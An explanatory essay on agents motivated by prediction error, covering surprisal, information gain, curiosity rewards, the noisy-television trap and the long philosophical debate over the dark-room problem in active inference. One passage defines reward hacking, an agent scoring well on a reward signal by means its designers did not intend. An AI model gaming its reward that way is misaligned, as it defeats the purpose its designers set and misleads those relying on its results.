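# Dark rooms and noisy televisions: how motivation by prediction error goes wrong

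## Four ways to be driven by prediction error

Prediction error is the mismatch between what an agent's model predicts and what the agent then observes. Some neuroscientists think every living thing survives by keeping this error small. This idea leads to the well-known dark-room problem, in which an agent that acts only to avoid errors stays in a dark, empty room because nothing there contradicts its predictions. Some computer scientists instead reward artificial agents for finding prediction errors, so that they explore when no other reward is available. The equally well-known difficulty here is the noisy-television problem, in which an agent with no other goal keeps watching a screen of static because its predictions never stop failing.

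Whether an agent can fall into either trap depends on which quantity motivates it, and much of the literature is imprecise about this quantity. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, counted 18 mathematical definitions of "surprise" and proved that some of them are interchangeable only under particular conditions. A few terms are enough to distinguish the main ones.

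### Predictions and how wrong they are

A generative model is the agent's internal account of how its observations come about, including what it expects of itself. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, build it from two parts: how probable each hidden state of the world is, P(s), and how probable each observation is in that state, P(o | s). Adding up over the states gives the probability of the observation itself:

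P(o) = Σₛ P(o | s) P(s)

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe someone who expects a warm, sunny morning and opens the curtains on fresh snow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person gave a cold front overnight a probability of 0.25, and snow a probability of 0.8 with the front and 0.1 without it. Their overall probability of snow was then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

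surprisal(o) = −log₂ P(o)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The snow carries 1.86 bits, and a dry street would have carried 0.46. An event the agent thought certain carries none, a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and one of ten equally likely outcomes carries 3.32. Many authors call this quantity "surprise", although it need not involve any feeling of astonishment. Its average over all possible outcomes is the entropy.

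Surprisal and prediction error are close relatives. If a forecaster predicts 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 22, the error is 2 and the squared error is 4. How bad that is depends on how sure the forecaster was. Precision measures this confidence: it is 1 divided by the variance that the forecaster expected. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) forecast the two combine as follows, now with natural logarithms:

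surprisal = ½ × precision × (error)² + ½ × ln(2π / precision)

With an expected variance of 1, the two-degree miss has a surprisal of 2.92. With a variance of 4, the miss counts for a quarter as much in the first term, and the total drops to 2.11. But the second term grows with the variance, so a variance of 100 brings the total back up to 3.24. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a neural network on essentially this expression, so that it learns to forecast both the next observation and its own likely error. As Modirshanechi and colleagues note, squared error and surprisal rise and fall together if the variance never changes. Using one for the other then does little harm, but when the variance changes, one can rise while the other falls.

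### What learning can remove

Some prediction errors go away with experience. A newcomer to a city mispredicts when buses will arrive until they learn the timetable. Someone guessing coin tosses, however, keeps making errors no matter how many tosses they watch. Statisticians call the newcomer's ignorance epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty, and the coin's randomness aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty.

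Mavor-Parker and colleagues split a learner's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from randomness in the world, bias from a model of the wrong form, and variance from too little data. An exploring agent should go where the variance is large, because that is the part more data will reduce. But the agent observes only the total error, and a large total may be nearly all noise.

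The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the learner. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) points out that the decimal digits of π look random to anything that guesses the next digit from the last few, yet a short program produces them all. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), noise for one class of models can be structure for a richer one, and *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring more features can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. *Position* (2025) attributes disputes over the label "aleatoric" to its dependence on definitions and model class.

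The reducible side is complicated too. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides uncertainty into three kinds instead of the usual two, because some ignorance remains however much data comes from the current source but disappears after a single sample from another. An agent choosing where to look may therefore gain nothing by staying longer in one place, even when there is something to learn.

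Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

information gain = Σₛ P(s after) × log₂ [ P(s after) / P(s before) ]

After seeing the snow, the person at the window should raise the probability of a cold front from 0.25 to 0.73. That is a gain of 0.72 bits, well short of the 1.86 bits of surprisal. A fair coin that everybody knows to be fair is the starker case: every toss has 1 bit of surprisal, and no toss changes anybody's mind about the coin. (Modirshanechi and colleagues put the earlier beliefs first in the comparison. The divergence is not symmetric, so their figure for the snow would be 0.71, and in other cases the gap is much wider.)

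### Rewards that an agent computes for itself

Most artificial agents that seek or avoid prediction errors come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that a person designed it around a task, as with the score in a game. Extrinsic rewards work badly when they are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player is rewarded only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever gets that far, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

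An intrinsic reward fills the gap. The agent computes it from its own learning or predictions instead of receiving it from the task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, also requires the computation to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden facts about the environment. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, borrow an example from psychology in which one pupil does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate does it for the grade. On their account, "intrinsic" does not just mean "inside the body", because a hungry agent looking for food has an extrinsic motive even though hunger is internal. Engineers often add intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together, with a weight on each, and can set either weight to zero.

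### The four objectives

An agent can act to keep its surprisal as low as possible. Active inference is the best-known theory of this kind. It builds on the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that organisms persist by keeping surprisal low. Computing surprisal exactly requires a sum over every possible hidden state, which is rarely practical, so the theory uses free energy instead. Free energy is surprisal plus the divergence of the agent's working belief from the belief that Bayes's rule would give it. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never below surprisal. If the person at the window sees the snow and still gives the cold front a probability of only 0.25, the free energy is 2.57 bits. Raising that probability to 0.73 lowers the free energy to 1.86 bits, which equals the surprisal.

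Active inference needs no separate reward signal. Sajid and colleagues treat a reward as an observation like any other, and encode how strongly the agent prefers each observation as a prior probability. Agents that plan ahead use a further quantity, expected free energy, which also counts the information a plan is likely to yield. An agent that simply minimises surprisal therefore implements only part of the theory.

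In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, described a system that rewarded prediction error instead of penalizing it. A neural network predicted the agent's next sensory inputs, and the agent received a reward in proportion to the network's errors. The system implicitly assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high, an assumption he later described as optimistic. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, is the best-known modern algorithm in this family. It rewards the agent with the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state, after a learned filter has reduced both to features that the agent's actions can affect.

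Schmidhuber's next design, in 1991, rewarded the agent for learning progress, which is the fall in its prediction error over time. He eventually generalised this into a theory of compression progress, in which a thing is interesting in proportion to the steepness of the learning curve. Things the agent already predicts perfectly are boring, and so are things it will never learn to predict. Psychologists have a similar theory for people. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) lists it as one of three main accounts of human curiosity, along with attraction to novelty and the wish to close a gap in one's knowledge.

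The remaining option is to seek information gain directly. In 1995, Schmidhuber and his collaborators gave an agent a reward equal to the divergence between its beliefs before and after each observation. Baldi and Itti later called the same idea Bayesian surprise and used it to explain where people look.

A derivation by Aubret and colleagues shows how information gain and error-seeking are connected. They compare the agent's model with a perfect model of the environment. The expected gain is the average of

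log P(o under the perfect model) − log P(o under the agent's model)

If we assume the world is deterministic, the perfect model gives every actual outcome a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the first term drops out and leaves only the agent's own surprisal. If the agent's forecast is Gaussian with fixed variance, that surprisal becomes a squared error. So an agent that seeks prediction error is seeking information on the assumption that nothing in its world is random.

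Researchers have long complained that these four are confused with one another. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) separates the level of prediction error from its change, and both from novelty, which requires a check against memory but no prediction. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), a survey with experiments, likewise puts rewards for error, reduction in error, amount learned and information gain in separate families.

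### Three rooms

A small example shows how far apart the objectives can be. An agent has ten visits to spend, and three rooms to choose from.

Room A shows the same picture every time, and the agent knows which one. Room B shows one of eight pictures at random, each equally likely, and the agent knows the odds. Nothing it could learn would improve on a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal is log₂ 8 = 3 bits at every visit. Room C shows a fixed sequence that the agent does not know. At first it gives the right picture a probability of only 1/8, but its surprisal falls by half a bit at each visit. By the third visit it gives the right picture a probability of 1/4, by the fifth 1/2, and from the seventh onwards it is certain.

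| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal at each visit (bits) | 0 every time | 3 every time | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Total surprisal over ten visits | 0 | 30 | 10.5 |
| Total fall in surprisal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total information gain | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |

The minimiser picks room A and stays there. Room C would produce just as little prediction error from the seventh visit, but the agent would first have to accumulate 10.5 bits of it, and no number of later visits would make up for that.

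The error seeker picks room B. The first visit to room C is equally rewarding, at 3 bits, so the agent could go there once without losing anything. After that, room B is always strictly better.

The progress seeker picks room C, the only room where surprisal falls. It makes half a bit of progress on each visit from the second to the seventh, 3 bits in all. After that, none of the three rooms offers any progress, so it values them all at zero.

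An agent that seeks information gain also picks room C, but it is rewarded at different times from the progress seeker. Suppose it uses Bayes's rule over a list of possible fixed sequences. Each picture rules out the sequences that do not fit, and the information gained equals the surprisal of that picture. The agent therefore gains 3 bits on the first visit, when the progress seeker has nothing to compare yet, and makes its last gain on the sixth. In room B, even a perfect model has a surprisal of 3 bits, the same as the agent's, so the information gain is zero.

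In 2008, Schmidhuber described situations much like rooms A and B, in which one agent always stays in the dark and another faces a screen of white noise. He classed both situations as boring because neither allows any compression progress.

### When the best score defeats the purpose

A degenerate optimum is behaviour that scores best on an objective as written but defeats what the objective was meant to produce or explain. The agent has made no mistake, since no course scores higher for the minimiser than ten visits to room A, or for the error seeker than ten visits to room B.

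Whether behaviour counts as degenerate therefore depends partly on what the system or theory is for. A thermostat that keeps its error small by holding a house at one temperature is working as intended. Predicting the same stillness is a problem for a theory meant to cover mice and people, because they do not spend their lives in the emptiest room they can find. An agent that never leaves room B has also failed if an engineer built it to explore.

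Motives other than prediction error can also have such optima. Belikov considers agents that seek empowerment, meaning they prefer situations where their own actions make a large and predictable difference to what happens next. Such an agent may spend its time flipping a switch with many settings.

Engineers use a related term, reward hacking, for scoring well on a reward signal by means that its designers did not intend. Reward hacking requires a designer and a signal, but a degenerate optimum requires neither, so the term "degenerate optimum" can also apply to a scientific theory whose equations, taken literally, predict behaviour that nobody has seen in any animal.

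## The dark-room objection and the reply that surprise depends on expectations

The dark-room objection is that the free-energy principle has a degenerate optimum, just as surprisal minimisation did in the three-room example. The objection applies equally to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and perceives, learns and acts by reducing the errors in those predictions.

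1. Whatever an agent does, it does in order to minimise its surprisal.
2. Surprisal is lowest where nothing ever happens, as in a dark, silent, empty room.
3. An agent that can reach such a room will therefore go in and stay.
4. People and other animals do no such thing.
5. So something besides minimising surprisal must move them.

Step 4 is hard to dispute, since an animal that settled in an empty room would starve before it had offspring. That leaves steps 1 and 2 to challenge. A defender can drop step 1 and accept that other mechanisms besides error minimisation also drive behaviour. The result is a respectable theory of parts of the brain, but it gives up on explaining all behaviour with one principle. Most defenders therefore reject step 2.

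*The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical survey of the debate, sets out much the same argument and distinguishes several worries within it. One is why the agent does not avoid all stimulation, and another is how reducing error alone could produce play and exploration. A third is that the usual explanation of why animals leave the room may be trivial, because it could fit any behaviour.

### From Thornton's puzzles to the dialogue of 2012

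The debate took shape in an exchange between Friston and Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex. Thornton published some puzzles about the free-energy principle, and Friston (2010) answered four of them in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*. The four puzzles were how an agent interprets ambiguous sensations, what builds the brain structures that represent the causes of sensations, what determines which causes those structures can represent, and what free energy adds if reducing surprise is a sufficient explanation.

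Friston replied that prior beliefs settle the ambiguous cases. He said that learning and natural selection build the structures by reducing free energy over different timescales, and that the form of the generative model fixes the range of causes. He also said that free energy matters because an agent can compute it. Friston does not mention the dark room in this reply, but most of his answers rely on the agent having a suitable generative model, and the later argument about dark rooms is largely about whether the theory may simply assume one.

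Two years later Friston and Thornton wrote a dialogue with Andy Clark, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012). The dialogue takes its format from the prologue of Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity. Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

### Entropy with and without a model

Friston's answer in the dialogue is aimed at step 2. He agrees that a dark room has low entropy, but he denies that this makes it unsurprising. The entropy of sensations depends only on the place:

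H(s) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here s is a sensation (not a hidden state, as in the earlier formulas) and p(s) is how often it occurs in that place. In a dark room the same sensation occurs every time, so H(s) is zero. Average surprisal also depends on the agent, because it uses the probability P(s | m) that the agent's model m gives to each sensation:

average surprisal = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ P(s | m)

Friston writes this average as H(s | m). Statisticians normally use that notation for something else and call this formula cross-entropy, which is the quantity his argument needs. Cross-entropy is never less than H(s), and it equals H(s) only when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events. A dark room therefore has zero surprisal only for an agent that is certain of darkness.

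Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a dark cave and open country where eight sights turn up equally often. A surface animal gives darkness a probability of 1/16 and divides the rest equally among the eight sights. A cave animal gives darkness 15/16 and divides the remaining 1/16 in the same way.

| | Entropy of sensations, H(s) | Average surprisal, surface animal | Average surprisal, cave animal |
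|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cave | 0 bits | 4.00 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Open country | 3 bits | 3.09 bits | 7.00 bits |

The cave has lower entropy for either animal, but the surface animal has less surprisal outside, so it leaves, while the cave animal stays. Friston points out that some animals, called troglophiles, have evolved to live in caves. His "model" includes the animal's body as well as its brain. Photoreceptors tuned to certain wavelengths, for example, embody an assumption about the light the animal will meet.

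The surface animal leaves the cave because it considers darkness less probable than any single outdoor sight. If it gave darkness a probability above 1/9, it would stay, even while expecting to spend most of its life outdoors. With a thousand equally common outdoor sights, the threshold drops to about 1 in 1,000, and most surface animals are in the dark far more often than that. A defender of the reply must therefore assume that animals also have expectations about sequences, such as that darkness gives way to light after some hours. Friston makes a similar claim, that an agent has to anticipate "a changing and itinerant world" because evolution shaped its model in one.

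### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton objected that the reply makes everything depend on the model. In his example, a man goes to watch a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch. The man can decide that he is at an athletics meeting instead. But how surprising the scene is depends on his interpretation, so the wish to reduce surprise cannot by itself explain where that interpretation came from.

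The hypothesis that agents reduce surprise leads to a dilemma. If we allow agents no interpretation, only the frequencies of raw sensory data, the hypothesis makes the definite but absurd prediction that they should block out their senses or head for the nearest dark room. If we allow them any interpretation we like, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the hypothesis becomes true by definition, since for any behaviour we can find an interpretation that makes it the least surprising thing to do.

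Thornton illustrates the second possibility with four camera robots built to film football matches. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. Each has a pink blob in the top corner of its picture. MIN1 models light falling on solid objects, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, in which blobs are normal, so it does nothing. MIN3 predicts texture in neighbouring pixels, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. MIN4 has a model of football and the real world, so it recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

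Clark thought Thornton had exaggerated the freedom here, because if robots have to survive and reproduce, selection will remove those that calculate probabilities in useless ways. Friston went further and claimed that for a given environment only one model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution tends to select it. Clark then asked what fixes the environment and the timescale, since many species share a wood and all seem to be doing well enough. Friston answered that the only job is to keep free energy low over time, and that one could in principle rank the woodland creatures by their average surprise.

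That answer leaves the same objection at the level of species. At home, the cave animal in the table averages 0.09 bits of surprise and the surface animal 3.09, but nobody would conclude that the cave animal is better adapted. Friston avoids this result by limiting the comparison to a single environment, but lineages also change environments. If evolution minimises surprise, as he holds, there should be some selection pressure on them to move into the least surprising habitat that can feed them. Some lineages have done so, but many have not.

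Friston accepted that part of his position is a tautology. He wrote that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and compared this with the circular claim that the fit survive. He thought the substantive part was the account of how organisms keep surprise low. The free-energy bound implies, for instance, that they must infer the causes of their sensations. Thornton replied that he could not see how a particular way of bounding surprise bears on the claim that reducing it prolongs life. He seems to be right about the dark room. The bound helps to explain how an agent with a given model could track its surprise, but the model still determines which room the agent prefers.

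### Why hunger does not settle it

Many people's first reaction to the dark room is that the agent would get hungry and go out to eat. Real animals do, but the philosopher Colin Klein asked whether prediction error has anything to do with it. Lying in the dark with his eyes shut, he could predict his hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If that forecast came true, an agent that only minimises prediction error would have no reason to leave.

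In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone quote this passage and turn it into a test for every reply. A theorist has to explain why minimising prediction error should make someone leave, not just give a good reason for leaving. Hunger as ordinarily understood fails the test because it is an additional motive. It can pass only if the agent's model never adapts to hunger and keeps expecting a full stomach, in which case the explanation depends on that expectation.

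Predictive coding is the best-known scheme for how a brain might compute prediction errors. Klein concluded in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that proposals for solving the dark-room problem within this scheme are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He allowed that the free-energy principle might escape, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

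Klein (2020) adds a point about speed in an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing*, by imagining someone who opens the front door to find an elephant. If the brain passes on only a simple signal that its guess was wrong, it needs many more guesses to arrive at "elephant", much as a parent offers a fussy toddler one snack after another. This slow method could be fatal if a lion were approaching. If the brain instead passes on the full difference between guess and elephant, it gains nothing over passing on the perception of the elephant itself. Friston had cited Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but Klein notes that in the same 1970 paper they call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A theory can therefore describe an animal's exit from the room in terms of error without having found the mechanism that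 gets it out, though none of this proves that brains don't minimise error.

### "I expect not to stay in dark rooms"

Friston's most direct version of the reply, from 2013, is that a dark room surprises us because "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Staying there contradicts this expectation about ourselves, so we can remove the error by walking out.

Sun and Firestone accept that, on this reply, minimising error can mean leaving the dark room. They worry that the same reasoning can too easily explain any behaviour. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't keep still, and they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

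Sun and Firestone compare the appeal to self-prediction with an episode from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement, roughly reward, could explain human behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves and make music alone, with nobody there to reward them. Skinner's answer was that people reward themselves, which he called "self-reinforcement". In his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky wrote that when reinforcement is stretched to cover whatever a person likes, the term "has no explanatory force". Sun and Firestone think self-prediction faces the same problem. Either we do not have predictions about how long we linger in rooms, and the account is false, or we have a prediction for everything we do, and the account is trivially true.

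The comparison is fair to the one-line version of the reply, but it would be less fair to a theory that could identify an animal's self-expectations before seeing what the animal does. Likewise, "she did it because it was rewarding" is empty if the only evidence of reward is that she did it, but not if the experimenter knows in advance what she finds rewarding.

### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that self-predictions follow a principle and are more than a list of excuses. An organism's model, they argue, has to be optimistic. Throughout a famine it may go on expecting adequate glucose, and the error that results drives the animal to forage. In their terms the expectation has high precision, so contrary evidence barely shifts it. Evolution supplies the precision for some bodily expectations, while repetition supplies it for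 habits and other people's example can supply it for social goals. A hunger striker is someone whose ideological expectations have temporarily acquired higher precision than the bodily ones. (Why the agent would not simply lower its expectations is a separate difficulty, which Sun and Firestone also raised.)

The evidence they offer is indirect. Patients who confidently expect pain relief from a placebo do feel less pain, with effects that reach the spinal cord, and the relief varies when experimenters manipulate the patients' confidence. This is good evidence that expectations can change how the body responds, but weaker evidence that they would make an agent leave a dark room, because the patients' pain fades without their doing anything. The equivalent would be an agent that stays in the room and feels less hungry because it expects to be full. They also mention that clinical depression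 seems to go with both greater realism and less motivation, as one would expect if optimism drives action, though depression might just as well cause both.

They also fairly object that ordinary psychology explains giving to charity by a wish to be charitable, which is hardly more informative. In their view predictive processing can do better, because it includes a method for working out how goals arise and fade. For example, a child who sees herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may revise that prediction, so that it stops working as a goal and becomes only a belief about her ability. They also call the theory highly testable, because once we specify an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

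Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by describing a "Homeostatic Room", which has an intravenous drip with the right electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body requires. Expectations about glucose and temperature all come true there, yet few people would want to stay. A defender can reply that people also optimistically expect friends and hikes. But Sun and Firestone argue that this reply brings desires back into the theory, because what counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. For example, an ascetic's optimistic forecast is a day of solitary meditation, while a sociable person's is a feast.

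Sun and Firestone's other objection is that people make pessimistic predictions without helping them come true. Someone who predicts he will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on him. If predictions drive action as the theory requires, his forecast should make him drink more, and friends who hear it should refill his glass to reduce their own prediction errors. Likewise, people don't try to cause a stock-market crash just because they predict one. Defenders could say that the man's real prediction is "I'll either drink too much or prevent it", or that his stated forecast isn't the one his brain uses. Sun and Firestone anticipate both replies and object that they let the theory assign whatever hidden prediction fits the outcome.

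Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) gave a different reply to the original article in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that an agent that minimises error over the long term will explore. Sun and Firestone doubted that this could explain everything people do for its own sake, such as riding rollercoasters.

### Expecting to leave and wanting to leave

Some simple algebra shows why the two sides keep talking past each other. Let u(s) be a number for how much an agent likes sensation s. Now define a set of probabilities from those likings:

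P(s) = 2^u(s) / Z

where Z is the total of 2^u(s) over all the sensations, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of s is then log₂ Z − u(s). Z is the same wherever the agent goes, so the place with the lowest average surprisal is always the place with the highest average liking. We can do this for any finite list of sensations and any likings at all. The surface animal in the table, for example, behaves exactly like one that cares nothing about prediction and likes each outdoor sight 0.91 units more than darkness.

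So if the only question is which room an animal chooses, "it expects light" and "it likes light" are the same hypothesis. This makes the triviality charge precise, but the minimisation rule still matters. If the surface animal kept its expectations but sought surprisal, it would stay in the cave, where its surprisal is 4 bits, against 3.09 outside. Given its expectations, then, minimising error does make it leave. But the same rule keeps the cave animal in place, and it doesn't explain why the two animals have different expectations. Natural selection can explain that, but it would also favour animals that left because of an ordinary appetite for food.

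The theory regains some content if the probabilities that guide action must be the same ones the agent uses to perceive the world. If the surface animal is trapped in the cave for a week, it should come to expect darkness in order to see accurately, but it should go on expecting light in order to keep trying to escape. A single set of probabilities cannot do both. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that predictive processing has split into two theories over this point, mostly unnoticed.

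The theory that Junker and colleagues call optimistic predictive processing has one kind of state, predictions, and some of these resist revision. On this theory minimising error does drive the agent out of the dark room, but the agent has to misjudge its surroundings in order to act, and objections like the drinker's apply in full. Preference predictive processing, which they trace to work by Friston and others in 2015, scores possible plans by expected free energy and stores the agent's beliefs about the world separately from the outcomes it prefers. In their example, an agent that prefers seeing red explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red. Such an agent could know that its room is dark and will stay dark, and look for the door anyway.

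Junker and colleagues conclude that the preferred outcomes are effectively desires, because they guide choice and need not change when beliefs do. Friston and his co-authors describe them as prior beliefs about what the agent will encounter, and the mathematics permits either description. But the agent's behaviour depends on how the preferences change. In a 2021 simulation by Noor Sajid and others, agents learned preferences in the same way as beliefs, by counting what they observed. Junker and colleagues compare this to a traveller who orders spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he must like it and eats it for the rest of his life. In one of the simulated worlds, where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agent learned to seek out obstacles. By the same reasoning, an agent raised in a dark room would learn to prefer the dark.

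### The exchange since 2024

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection almost in its original form in his 2024 book *Living on Earth*. He argues that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible, and that since this is a biological dead end, perception and action must have some further purpose.

The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2026), reviewing Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston's textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* under the same title, argues that the objection fails because surprise is always relative to a model, and human models differ from those of cave animals. Friston gave the same answer in 2012, and it addresses the claim that a dark room must be unsurprising to everyone. Godfrey-Smith's larger claim is harder to dismiss, because Lundh includes preferences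 in the human model, such as a preference for light over darkness. Elsewhere in the review, he admits that he has difficulty with the textbook's account of preferences as beliefs that preferred states are likely, especially for bacteria, and if preferences are not beliefs, there is more to life than reducing surprise.

Lundh also quotes Friston's 2018 remark that the first thing anyone does on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because doing so resolves uncertainty. That is a reason to turn on the lights, but if they show a bare room, nothing in it remains uncertain, and the person still needs a reason to leave.

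## Does planning ahead turn error minimisation into curiosity?

Another answer to the dark-room objection is that an agent which looks far enough ahead will explore, even if it does not dislike darkness, because an ignorant agent cannot keep its errors small for long. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald, Friston and colleagues (2013) gave an early version of this argument in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. Seth and colleagues put it more strongly in their reply to Sun and Firestone, writing that an agent has to be curious and sensation-seeking now to minimise surprise later.

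Planning ahead could turn error minimisation into curiosity in either of two ways. Exploration may prevent more error later than it causes now, because the agent learns from it. Or the agent may value information for its own sake, because the quantity it minimises when planning includes a term that rewards gaining information. Seth and colleagues appeal to both. Ordinary planning is enough to explain why an agent would go out of its way to learn something useful, but the information term comes from a formula whose origin is disputed.

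### When exploring pays for itself

Planning further ahead does not by itself make an error-minimising agent curious. In the three-room example, the agent that minimised surprisal would stay in room A even if it had a thousand visits. Exploration lowers total surprisal in the long run only if there is something better than the dark room that the agent cannot safely reach without learning more.

Suppose the dark room has two doors, one to a garden and the other to a cellar with no way out, and a corridor nearby shows which is which. As in the previous section, the agent's preferences are probabilities, and the surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. Natural logarithms give surprise in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Let the garden have a probability of 0.5, the dark room 0.2, the cellar 0.1, and each of the two views possible from the corridor 0.1. Ten visits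 to the dark room give a total surprise of 16.1 nats. Choosing a door at random and spending all ten visits behind it gives 15.0 nats on average. One visit to the corridor followed by nine to the garden gives only 8.5 nats.

This agent explores because it likes the garden, not out of curiosity. Without the garden and the cellar, entering the corridor only makes the agent worse off, however far ahead it plans. Seth and colleagues' claim that the agent must explore therefore depends on the credit for information. Sun and Firestone's example of rollercoasters is similar, since the ride is of no obvious use later, and Seth and colleagues conceded that their approach might not explain it "in the details". They did not regard this as a failure, because they see the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself.

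### The expected free energy of a plan

That credit is one of two terms in the expected free energy, the score that active-inference agents give to a plan. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) sets it out in essentially this form:

G(π) = − E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln P_C(o) ]

Here π is the plan, s the hidden state of the world and o a future observation. E is an average over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. Q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of the state under the plan, Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe after seeing o, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The first average is the expected information gain. P_C(o) is a probability that represents how much the agent prefers o, so the second term is larger when the agent expects observations it prefers less. The agent favours plans with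 a low G, so it can accept a less preferred outcome if it expects to learn enough.

The earlier example of the dark room and the corridor, without the garden or the cellar, shows what this does. The building has one of two equally likely layouts, and the corridor shows the agent which. The agent's probability for the true layout rises from 0.5 to 1, so the information gain is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, about 0.69 nats. There is also a television that shows one of two pictures at random. The agent knows this, so neither picture changes its beliefs and the information gain is zero. The gain in the dark room is also zero.

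The table gives the expected free energy of one visit for three invented sets of preferences. With flat preferences, each of the five possible sights has a probability of 0.2. With a mild preference for the dark, darkness has a probability of 0.3, each corridor view 0.2 and each television picture 0.15. With a strong preference for the dark, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1.

| Preferences | Dark room | Corridor, layout unknown | Corridor, layout known | Television |
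|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.61 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Mild preference for the dark | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Strong preference for the dark | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 2.30 |

The agent leaves the dark room if the corridor's extra preference penalty is below 0.69, which means its preferences make darkness less than twice as probable as a view of the corridor. The penalty is 0.41 under the mild preference, so the agent leaves, and 1.20 under the strong one, so it stays. The television never scores better than the dark room.

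After one visit to the corridor, the agent has no more information to gain. An agent with a mild preference for the dark then goes straight back to the dark room. An agent with flat preferences is indifferent between all three places, so it has no reason to avoid the dark room. Because any fixed world contains only so much to learn, rewarding information gain postpones the dark-room problem without removing it.

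A defender can reply that real environments keep changing. Suppose the layout switches with a probability of 0.1 between one visit and the next. One step after looking, the agent would gain only 0.33 nats from looking again, which is less than the 0.41-nat penalty for looking under the mild preference. Two steps after looking, the gain is 0.47 nats. An agent that plans one step ahead will therefore alternate between the dark room and the corridor, like an animal that keeps checking the entrance of its burrow. This is much more lifelike than staying in the dark for ever, but it depends on the agent's belief that the layout changes, and an agent that was certain of a fixed layout would stop looking.

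The television's score also depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent had no idea how often each picture came up, the first picture would give it 0.19 nats of information about the odds, and the second would give it 0.14. The television becomes less attractive as the agent learns that the pictures are random.

### An older score that likes static

In their 2013 argument, Schwartenbeck and colleagues used a different formula, defining the value of a plan as the negative of the divergence between the outcomes it is likely to produce and the outcomes the agent desires. They showed that this value equals the expected utility of the outcomes plus their entropy. When one outcome is much better than the rest, utility dominates and the agent pursues it, but when the outcomes are about equally good, entropy dominates and the agent tries to visit all of them. They suggest this is why people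 care more about variety when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars.

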